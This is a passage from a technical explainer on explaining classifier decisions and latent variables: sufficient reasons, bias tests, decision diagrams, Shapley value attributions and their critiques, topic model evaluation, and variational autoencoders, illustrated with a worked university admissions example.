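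The guarantee covers all inputs, including impossible ones, so reasons can be longer than necessary. Suppose the university let only first-time applicants sit the exam. Anyone who had passed would then be a first-time applicant, so "W, F and E" could be shortened to "W and E". *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) redefines sufficient reasons to take account of such rules, which shortens the explanations.

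Fairness is harder, but sufficient reasons can help test one aspect of it. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. In their example, a classifier admits people with good grades who also passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob is a man with good grades who failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. His sufficient reasons are "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich hometown". His admission is biased because gender and hometown are both protected.

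Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. One reason for her admission is "good grades and passed exam", so the decision to admit her isn't biased. But her other reason, "good grades and rich hometown", proves that the classifier makes a biased decision about somebody else. An auditor can therefore sometimes detect a biased classifier from one unbiased decision.

This test finds only direct use of a protected feature. If work experience were much easier to get for applicants from rich families, the original admissions classifier could favour them heavily and still pass. Analysing the classifier also cannot show which features should be protected, so somebody has to decide.

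### Turning the classifier into a decision diagram

A person can list every input when there are four features, but 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion inputs, so researchers first convert the classifier into a compact logical form. Shih and colleagues use an ordered decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that tests the features in a fixed order and ends in "yes" or "no". It gives the same decision as the Bayesian network on every input, but it contains no probabilities.

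For the admissions classifier, the diagram could test W first and then G. Applicants with both get a "yes" immediately, and applicants with neither get a "no". For applicants with only one of the two, the diagram also has to test F and E.

Before the network takes F and E into account, it gives a posterior of about 0.12 for someone with W only and 0.14 for someone with G only. But both get in if they have F and E, and not otherwise. The same is true of anyone whose probability at this stage is between about 0.097 and 0.288. The diagram can therefore send both kinds of applicant to the same question about F. This merging is the main idea in Chan and Darwiche's algorithm, and it reduces the diagram from 15 questions to five.

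The reduction in size can be much larger. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91% accuracy. There are 65,536 possible voting records, but the diagram had only 630 nodes.

Merging doesn't always help this much. For a naive Bayes classifier with n yes-or-no features, Chan and Darwiche prove an upper limit on the diagram's size that grows like 2^(n/2), which is far better than 2^n but still exponential. Shih and colleagues prove that the conversion is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

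Their proof uses a known hard problem, splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They build a classifier with one feature per number and a prior of 50%. Each feature adds its number to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) if present and subtracts it if absent. The log-odds are then zero exactly when the numbers for the present features have the same sum as the numbers for the absent ones.

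Reversing every feature reverses the sign of the total, so if no equal split exists, exactly half of all inputs have a total above zero. If one does exist, some totals are zero and fewer than half are positive. For the numbers 1, 2 and 4, four of the eight inputs have positive totals. For 1, 2 and 3, only three do, because 1 + 2 = 3 makes two of the totals zero. Counting the "yes" inputs is easy once a diagram is available, so a fast way to build diagrams would also solve the splitting problem quickly.

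### A shortcut for naive Bayes

Finding one sufficient reason is much easier than building the whole diagram. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, use the fact that the features of a naive Bayes classifier simply add up on the log-odds scale, much like points on a scorecard. An applicant with none of the four features starts at −8.68, and each feature she has adds points:

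| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| G | 5.57 |
| W | 5.38 |
| F | 2.23 |
| E | 1.33 |

A posterior of 0.50 corresponds to log-odds of zero, so she needs at least 8.68 points. To find a shortest sufficient reason, the algorithm sorts her features by points and adds them, largest first, until the total reaches 8.68. G and W together give about 10.9, so it stops there. The other two reasons also reach the threshold, with W, F and E giving 8.94 points and F, E and G giving 9.13. G and F together give only 7.80.

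Sorting is fast even with thousands of features. There is no conflict with the hardness result, because the algorithm only has to find the worst case for one applicant, while a diagram must be able to answer questions about all of them, such as how many possible applicants would get in. (The points divide up the log-odds exactly. Dividing up the probability itself takes more work, and the next section covers the usual method, Shapley values.)

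Marques-Silva and colleagues also give an algorithm that lists all the sufficient reasons for a decision, with only a short wait between one and the next. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 public datasets, and listing up to a million reasons per decision never took more than 12 seconds. An existing program, which first compiles the classifier into a logical diagram, compiled only nine of the 37 within limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. That program accepts only yes-or-no features, so they recoded the data for it, which they acknowledge isn't ideal.

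### Larger networks

The shortcut needs features whose effects add up, and in most Bayesian networks they don't. For other structures, researchers still have to compile the classifier, which has recently become much faster. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (March 2026), Zhang and Darwiche tested a new algorithm on 554 problems from five networks, with 13 to 30 features per problem. Given up to four hours per problem, it solved 492, while the best earlier method for networks of any structure solved 166.

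The new algorithm works through the features in groups and stops as soon as the values seen so far settle the decision. It produces a more general kind of logical circuit than a decision diagram, and it can handle classifiers with more than two answers. On one problem with 22 features, and so about 4.2 million possible inputs, the earlier method took nearly seven hours. The new algorithm took 30 seconds and produced a circuit with 2,453 nodes.

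Even so, 62 problems remained unsolved, and 30 features is not many. A small black-and-white image has hundreds of pixels.

A separate problem is that a decision can have too many reasons to read, or reasons that are too long. For one Republican in the voting example, Shih and colleagues found 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which listed nine of the 16 votes. In the tests by Marques-Silva and colleagues, the average decision had more than 29,000 sufficient reasons. Each is a correct explanation, but nobody could read them all, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

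### Explanations that hold with high probability

Explanations can be shorter if they need to hold only for most inputs. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) compares two ways to measure how close a set of features comes to being sufficient. Both weight inputs by how likely they are, which requires a probability distribution over the features.

One is the same-decision probability from the biopsy example, which here is the chance that learning the unknown features would leave the decision unchanged. The other is the expected prediction, which is the average of the model's probabilities over the possible values of those features.

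Suppose the university knows only that the applicant with all four features has work experience. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she merits a place is

(0.30 × 0.96) / (0.30 × 0.96 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.288 / 0.358 ≈ 0.80

This is also the expected prediction, because the network supplies both the predictions and the distribution over the features.

An applicant with W gets in if she also has G, or if she has both F and E. The chance of this is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.70 × 0.40 ≈ 0.978 among applicants who merit a place, and 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.20 × 0.15 ≈ 0.137 among the others. Weighting these by 0.80 and 0.20 gives a same-decision probability of about 0.81.

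Work experience alone makes a "yes" 81% likely, but it isn't a sufficient reason. If she had none of the other features, her posterior would be 0.0354 and the decision would be "no". According to the model, about 12% of applicants with work experience have none of the other features. An explanation that holds with 81% probability describes how applicants with work experience usually fare, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will admit any particular one of them.

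The two measures are close here, but only the same-decision probability depends on the threshold. If the university raised its threshold to 0.95, the expected prediction would still be 0.80, but the chance of a "yes" would drop to about 0.65. The same-decision probability also counts a posterior of 0.51 and one of 0.99 as the same "yes". Wang and colleagues prefer the expected prediction partly because doctors, for example, care about the probability of cancer as well as the final decision.

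They also prove that a high expected prediction ensures a certain same-decision probability. For a "yes" decision,

same-decision probability > (expected prediction − threshold) / (highest possible prediction − threshold)

With W alone, this gives a lower limit of (0.804 − 0.50) / (0.997 − 0.50) ≈ 0.61. The true value is 0.81, but the lower limit is useful when the exact value would take too long to compute.

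### Probabilistic circuits

Computing the same-decision probability exactly is NP-hard even for naive Bayes. Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019) note in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* that computing expected predictions is also NP-hard, even for a logistic regression whose inputs follow a naive Bayes distribution. Researchers avoid this by choosing models in which the calculation is easy. The most general family of such models is called probabilistic circuits.

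A probabilistic circuit computes a probability using only multiplications and weighted sums. The admissions model is a small example. The probabilities of the individual features are at the bottom. One node multiplies the probabilities for applicants who merit a place, and another multiplies those for everyone else. A sum at the top adds the two products with weights of 0.30 and 0.70.

To find the probability of W when the other features are unknown, the program replaces each unknown feature's probability with 1 and runs the circuit once, instead of going through all eight combinations of F, E and G. The result is 0.30 × 0.96 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.358, the denominator in the calculation above.

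This works because the parts of each product in the circuit have no variables in common (decomposability), and the parts of each sum all have the same variables (smoothness). Leland and Choi (2025) explain in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* that probabilities of this kind are very hard to compute in general, but that under suitable conditions the time grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit. Finding the most probable combination of values quickly also requires that, for any complete input, at most one part of each sum is above zero. Different combinations of conditions make different calculations feasible (*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, 2026).

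The predictor and the distribution over its inputs can also be separate models. Khosravi and colleagues show how to compute expected predictions exactly and quickly when both models are circuits that split up the variables in the same way and the predictor is a regression model. For classifiers that output a probability, their method only approximates the expected prediction.

Wang and colleagues measured how much shorter the explanations become. On a dataset with 11 features, exact sufficient reasons contained an average of 4.3 features. With two-feature explanations, the decision stayed the same with an average probability of 95%.

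They also tested Anchors, a popular method that looks for a set of features that usually preserves the decision. Anchors checks this by making random changes to the input. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, they set Anchors to find explanations that would hold at least 95% of the time, but estimated that the explanations it produced held only 66% of the time on average. Their own explanations held 86% of the time with the same number of pixels, and 99% of the time with ten pixels. On the dataset with 11 features, however, Anchors did about as well as their method.

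All these percentages depend on a distribution over applicants that Wang and colleagues learned from the data. An exact sufficient reason doesn't need such a distribution, but a probabilistic one does, so an error in the distribution can make the stated 95% wrong even if the classifier hasn't changed.

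## Dividing a predicted probability among the inputs

In the admissions example, the applicant with all four features has a posterior of 0.9971, while the average over all applicants is 0.30. A feature attribution divides the difference, about 0.697, among her work experience (W), first-time application (F), exam pass (E) and good grades (G).

One way to divide a predicted probability among the features is to reveal them one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. If the university learns about W first, the probability that she merits a place rises from 0.30 to 0.80, so W gets 0.50. If it learns about W last, the probability rises only from 0.972 to 0.997, so W gets 0.025. The order matters, as it did for the findings in the chest clinic.

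### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley dealt with the same problem in 1953, for players who earn a payoff together and have to share it. His solution was to average each player's contribution over every possible order of joining. Four features have 24 orders. In general, with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. For predictions, v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the change in the average prediction when i becomes known too.

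*shapr* (2025) credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using Shapley values to explain predictions, in 2010. The best-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced along with software to estimate it. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, list the four axioms that Shapley's formula satisfies:

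- Efficiency: the values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always make the same difference to v get the same value.
- Dummy: an input that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of several other such functions, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of properties. One of these properties, consistency, requires that the value assigned to an input never falls when the model changes so that the input's contribution stays the same or increases, whatever the other inputs are.

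LIME, an older method, fits a simple model around one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. They run the original model on each copy, then fit a linear model to the results, using only a few inputs and giving more weight to copies close to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In one of their examples, a classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either. They acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the original model is highly non-linear even near the input.

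Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if the altered copies are weighted in one particular way, and they used this result to build an estimator called Kernel SHAP. LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, so its scores may not add up to the prediction.

### Filling in the absent inputs

The axioms guarantee a fair division of v, but they don't specify what v should be. A classifier with four inputs needs a value for each, so if only W is known, the other three values have to be filled in somehow.

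The conditional version uses the expected prediction from the previous section, which averages over applicants who share the known values. The marginal version averages over all applicants. For W alone, the conditional average is 0.80 and the marginal average is 0.42. They differ because W and G usually go together. In this model, 80% of applicants with work experience have good grades, compared with 37% of all applicants. A third version replaces each absent input with its value in a single reference case, such as an applicant with none of the four features.

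| Feature | Conditional | Marginal | Single reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: work experience | 0.234 | 0.271 | 0.382 |
| G: good grades | 0.226 | 0.285 | 0.410 |
| F: first-time applicant | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.129 |
| E: passed the exam | 0.104 | 0.056 | 0.076 |
| Total | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.997 |

Every column satisfies the four axioms for its own v, but the rankings differ. Work experience ranks first in the conditional version, while good grades rank first in the other two. The exam gets almost twice as much credit in the conditional version as in the marginal one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the conditional and marginal versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

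The choice is easy to miss because all three are called Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but made it practical by assuming independent inputs as an approximation, which gives the marginal average. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular shap package still mainly estimates marginal values, while the shapr package estimates conditional ones.

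The marginal version runs the model on combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur. *shapr* warns that this can mislead when inputs depend strongly on each other, because the training data contained no such combinations. The conditional version can credit an input that the model ignores, as it did with body mass index in the mortality model described earlier. Neither version has a causal meaning without assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers rarely state them.

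The conditional version also requires information about how the inputs depend on each other, which a generative model can supply. The admissions network is generative, so it gives every conditional average exactly, but a discriminative neural network needs a second model that describes the inputs. For each of the 2^M sets S of the M inputs, the second model generates plausible values for the inputs outside S, the program runs the predictor on each completed case, and the average of the results estimates v(S).

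Errors in the second model become errors in the attribution. Olsen and Christensen tested several ways of estimating the conditional average on simulated data with eight inputs, where they knew the true Shapley values. Methods that assumed Gaussian (bell-curve) or nearly Gaussian data did best because the data were Gaussian, and they became notably less accurate when the data followed a different distribution. More flexible generative models did well when the inputs were weakly correlated. At stronger correlations, TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, was more accurate. It estimates the averages without generating any cases.

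Even realistic substitutes can distort the result. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, studied a language model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Replacing missing words with random words often misranked "plot" and "but", and so did replacing them with words that suited the context. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but gave "practice is fun but brief" 51%, so when "practice" replaces "plot", the score for "plot" partly reflects the effect of "practice" on the prediction. Lu's benchmark for the right ranking is debatable, since it came from testing rankings that researchers had proposed.

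### An input that fixes the output and gets zero

When the inputs are independent, the conditional and marginal versions give the same values, but those values can still surprise people. For example, a model might have two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model outputs 0.5 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 0.2 if x₂ = 0 and 0.6 if x₂ = 1.

At the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5, and x₁ = 1 guarantees this by itself. The Shapley values depend on four averages:

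| Known | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.50 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.50 |

There are only two orders, so each value is the average of two changes:

φ₁ = ½ × [(0.50 − 0.45) + (0.50 − 0.55)] = 0
φ₂ = ½ × [(0.55 − 0.45) + (0.50 − 0.50)] = 0.05

The input that determines the output gets zero, and the other one gets all the credit. The dummy axiom still holds. It requires that an input that never changes v get zero, but other inputs can also get zero if their changes to v cancel out, as they do here.

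Apart from a constant shift in its outputs, the example belongs to a family that Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) use in *The Explanation Game* to argue that SHAP is flawed. In their terms, an input is relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason and irrelevant otherwise. Here x₁ is relevant and x₂ irrelevant. Their research group had already shown in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that an irrelevant input can get the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

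Some of these examples are classifiers with classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7, and averaging class labels makes little sense. That objection doesn't apply to a model that outputs probabilities. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) also construct a continuous model with the same problem, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

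They trace the problem to the averages, which include cases very different from the one being explained. Suppose the model's output at (0, 0) were 0.4 instead of 0.2. The output would stay the same for everyone with x₁ = 1, but the score of x₁ at (1, 1) would fall from 0 to −0.025.

### Scoring sufficiency instead

The 2025 and 2026 papers keep Shapley's formula and replace v. The new v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, so an irrelevant input always gets zero. In the two-input example, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the decision to admit the applicant with all four features, W and G get 1/3 each, and F and E get 1/6 each.

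For numerical outputs, someone has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. If the tolerance in the two-input example is 0.15, then 0.5 and 0.6 count as the same output, x₂ = 1 also becomes sufficient, and the two inputs get 1/2 each. The new scores also don't measure the size of the effect. With no tolerance, they would be the same if the model output 0.9 whenever x₁ = 1.

Checking sufficiency is hard for large models, so Marques-Silva and colleagues wrote a program, nuSHAP, that checks it only against a sample of inputs. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of each ranking. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all of the tests.

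The comparison shows that the two methods give different answers, but it can't show that SHAP's are wrong unless the user wants to know about sufficiency. The sampling is also a problem, because the digit images have 784 pixels and the program used about 2,900 samples per explanation. A set of pixels may look sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample.

One reply to the critique is that average contribution and sufficiency are different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, arguing that a score of zero for a crucial input would mislead decision-makers whatever it was supposed to mean. But the score has a clear meaning as the average change in the expected prediction from learning that input's value. If someone knows neither value, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected prediction by 0.10, and learning that x₁ = 1 raises it by 0.05.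 If they already know the other value, learning x₂ changes nothing and learning x₁ lowers the prediction by 0.05. The correct averages are therefore zero for x₁ and 0.05 for x₂.

The critique is better supported where it concerns how people interpret the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite research on cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result. The two-input example shows that a Shapley value near zero doesn't imply that an input has no effect.

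### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution can tell users how the model would respond to a small change in an input. For instance, would a higher income raise or lower this applicant's predicted chance of getting a loan? Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline, such as the training data.
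- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

Marginal SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Conditional SHAP is complete, but with dependent inputs it isn't linear in this sense, because it can credit an input whose own function is zero. LIME isn't complete.

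The theorem also assumes that the input varies over a continuous range and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough. The theorem does not cover the admissions classifier, because its inputs are yes-or-no.

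Suppose a user looks at the attribution and says either "rising" or "falling". Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that rise near this case, that the user correctly says "rising". Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fall, that the user correctly says "falling". The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

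The proof relies on finding two models that behave in opposite ways near the case but have the same attribution. Suppose income is the only input and is spread evenly from 0 to 100, in thousands. One model outputs income/100 and the other outputs 1 − income/100. At an income of 50, both models output 0.5, which is also their average output. Completeness therefore requires income to have a score of zero in both, although a rise in income would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second.

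At an income of 80, these two models get scores of 0.3 and −0.3, so the user can tell them apart. But a more flexible model can behave identically near 80 and bend elsewhere, which changes its average and therefore its score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any behaviour near the case is compatible with any score. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same score, and a user who sees only the score can't distinguish them. If the user answers "rising" with probability p and "falling" otherwise, the answer is right with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one.

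This result covers the worst case, and real models might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a very simple family of one-input models with a randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the input did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on the three image datasets.

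### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether a model is sensitive to an input, the user tries n random values near the original and answers "yes" if any of them changes the output by more than a chosen amount ε. If the model really ignores the input, the answer is always "no", so specificity is 1. Sensitivity is

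1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the neighbourhood and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to get above 90%. The guarantee also depends on L, which may be hard to establish for a large network. Still, the user gets an answer to their question with a known chance of error, which the attribution couldn't provide.

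### Disagreement between methods

The methods measure different things, so applying several of them to one prediction often produces conflicting explanations. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) says that LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients frequently contradicted each other in that research. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), practitioners have no reliable way to resolve these conflicts. That paper also applies a single method, SHAP, to different models and finds that the attributions can differ even when the predictions agree.

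Some of the disagreement is noise, because LIME and Kernel SHAP both use random samples. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, separated this noise from real changes by running each method repeatedly on the same case. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP from one run to the next.

Patel also tested the effect of grouping people's ages into bands before computing the explanation, without changing the classifier. Kernel SHAP's score for age changed by more than its own noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did in only two. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94%, depending on the condition, had a large change in their SHAP scores while their predicted class stayed the same.

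More samples can reduce the noise, but they can't resolve a disagreement between methods that measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes sense only after someone has chosen the properties they want. They propose that anyone publishing attributions state how they handled absent inputs and what reference they used. Someone who wants to hide how a model works can make its attributions look harmless while barely changing its predictions.

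## Hidden variables that seem to have a meaning: topic models and image generators

Every variable in the chest clinic network had a name before anyone filled in a probability table. In many larger generative models, the latent variables get any meaning they have only through training. People then name each variable based on what it does, perhaps "healthcare" for a list of words or "size" for a number that makes the object in a picture grow. The name may not fit, and even if it does, a different set of latent variables might account for the data equally well.

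### A recipe for documents

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most influential topic model, describes documents as if a random recipe had produced them. Each topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and the user decides how many topics there are. The recipe for one document is:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions, for example 60% film and 40% technology.
2. For each word, draw a topic using those proportions.
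3. Draw the word itself from that topic's distribution.

The proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Word order plays no part.

Suppose "movie" has a probability of 3% in the film topic and 0.1% in the technology topic. The probability that any given word in this document is "movie" is then

0.60 × 0.03 + 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0184

and by Bayes' rule, a "movie" that does appear has a 98% chance of having come from the film topic.

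To fit the model, a program starts with real documents and looks for topics and proportions that would make their words probable. Computing the exact posterior distribution over these topics and proportions takes too long, so programs approximate it. They return topics without names. People usually see each topic as a list of its most probable words, such as "play, film, movie, theater", and the reader supplies the label "film".

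### Spotting the intruder

Researchers used to judge topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model gives to documents kept out of its training data. This measures prediction but does not assess the topics themselves. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tests of whether people can make sense of the topics.

In word intrusion, participants see a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If a topic has no clear theme, participants have to guess. In topic intrusion, participants read a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics. Three are the document's most prominent topics according to the model, and participants have to find the fourth, which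 doesn't belong.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Besides LDA, they used pLSI, an older model that assumes no distribution for the topic proportions, and the correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together. Eight paid online workers did each task.

The correlated topic model generally predicted held-out documents best, but people usually found its topics the hardest to understand. LDA usually did best on word intrusion. Models with a higher likelihood tended to do worse on word intrusion. In one LDA topic, the top words were "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic.

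The test may have put the correlated topic model at a disadvantage, because an intruder could come from a closely related topic and so be difficult to spot. Three models and two collections are too few to show that better prediction always makes topics less readable, but they are enough to show that likelihood is no substitute for asking people. The arithmetic above suggests that this is because likelihood depends on totals such as 0.0184, which can be the same whether or not the topics behind them mean anything to a reader.

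### Coherence scores

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a score that a computer could calculate. The most common is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

NPMI = log[ P(both) / (P(first word) × P(second word)) ] / −log P(both)

The probabilities come from counting words in a large reference collection, usually within a window of ten words. If two words each occur in 1% of windows and occur together in 0.1%, their NPMI is log(10) / log(1,000), or about 0.33. Unrelated words score 0, and words that only occur together score 1. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

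NPMI correlated with human judgments of older models such as LDA. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) checked whether this was still true of newer models that use neural networks. They first reviewed 40 papers proposing such models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics, but none had tested this systematically on people.

They then compared LDA with two neural models, with at least 15 people judging each topic. One of the neural models clearly scored best on NPMI. People did slightly better at word intrusion with that model's topics, but gave LDA's topics higher ratings. Hoyle and colleagues also estimated how often a significant difference in coherence scores between two models was a false alarm, meaning that people judged the models equally good. Even for the best-performing scores, about a fifth of the significant differences were false alarms.

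NPMI tends to be higher for obscure topics. One topic of stock-market abbreviations, including "otc", "qtr" and "nyse", had an NPMI of 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3. Another topic, containing "medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients", had an NPMI of 0.13 and a rating of 2.8.

Word intrusion has a similar weakness. Only 23% of participants found the intruder in a topic containing "bedroom, bath, taxes, market, broker". These words seem unrelated unless the reader knows that the newspaper printed property listings. So a topic can fail the test and still be useful to someone who knows the collection.

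The mismatch is also large in specialised collections. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science and had philosophy students judge the topics. Top2Vec had the highest coherence scores but the worst result on word intrusion, at 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence scores but the best result, at 90%. Top2Vec came first in a new test, in which students had to say whether eight words came from one topic or two. Its topics were easy to tell apart, even though each was hard to interpret. Each test had only five students, so the margins of error are wide.

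### Language models as judges of topics

Researchers have tried language models as a cheaper substitute for human judges since at least 2023, when Stammbach and colleagues had models do the rating and word intrusion tasks. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its task on how social scientists use topics. Someone studying whether donations influence politicians might label a topic "healthcare" or "medical research", and the choice would change what the findings mean. The top words are not enough to choose between the labels, so the judge also reads seven documents with different levels of the topic, then names the category and scores how well seven more documents fit it.

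People and language models did this for topics from three models, fitted to Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills. On individual documents, the better language models, including GPT-4o, agreed with the human judges at least as well as a typical human judge did, under a test that slightly favours the language model. NPMI had essentially no correlation with the human results. LDA did at least as well as the two newer models.

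When ProxAnn ranked whole topics from best to worst, its agreement with people was weaker, with correlations mostly below 0.5, though single human judges did no better. ProxAnn also simulates only one judge, so it can't reveal disagreement among several people, which is a strong sign of a bad topic.

Results are less encouraging when a language model sees only a topic's top words. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), a language model gave the same coherence ratings to a topic about logic and a topic about neural networks, while people found the neural network topic easier to interpret on every measure. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) reports that two such tests, a rating and a simulated word intrusion task, correlated at only 0.51 to 0.68. In *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), a language model read a document and chose which of two topic models described it better, and the resulting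 rankings agreed closely with human ones. Giving the language model documents to read seems to help, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

### Image generators with dials

A variational autoencoder (VAE) does for images roughly what LDA does for documents. To generate an image, it first draws a short list of latent numbers, z, each independently from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A neural network called the decoder then turns z into an image, x. Another network, the encoder, takes an image and produces an approximate posterior q(z | x), which describes the values of z that could have led to that image.

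Training adjusts both networks to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the training images:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E is over values of z drawn from q(z | x), so the first term is higher when the networks reconstruct the image accurately. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution for that image is from the standard Gaussian, p(z). The first term minus the KL term is never more than the log-likelihood of the image, so increasing this difference raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

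Researchers hoped that each latent number would come to control one factor in the images. For pictures of a simple shape, one number might control its size, another its rotation and another its position. Researchers call such a model disentangled. A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the KL term by a number greater than 1. This limits how much information z can carry about the image and pushes the latent numbers towards independence, which was supposed to make each one more likely to control a single factor.

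### Why the images can't fix the dials

Suppose that training has succeeded perfectly, so that z₁ controls size and z₂ controls rotation. Now define two new latent numbers by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2
u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

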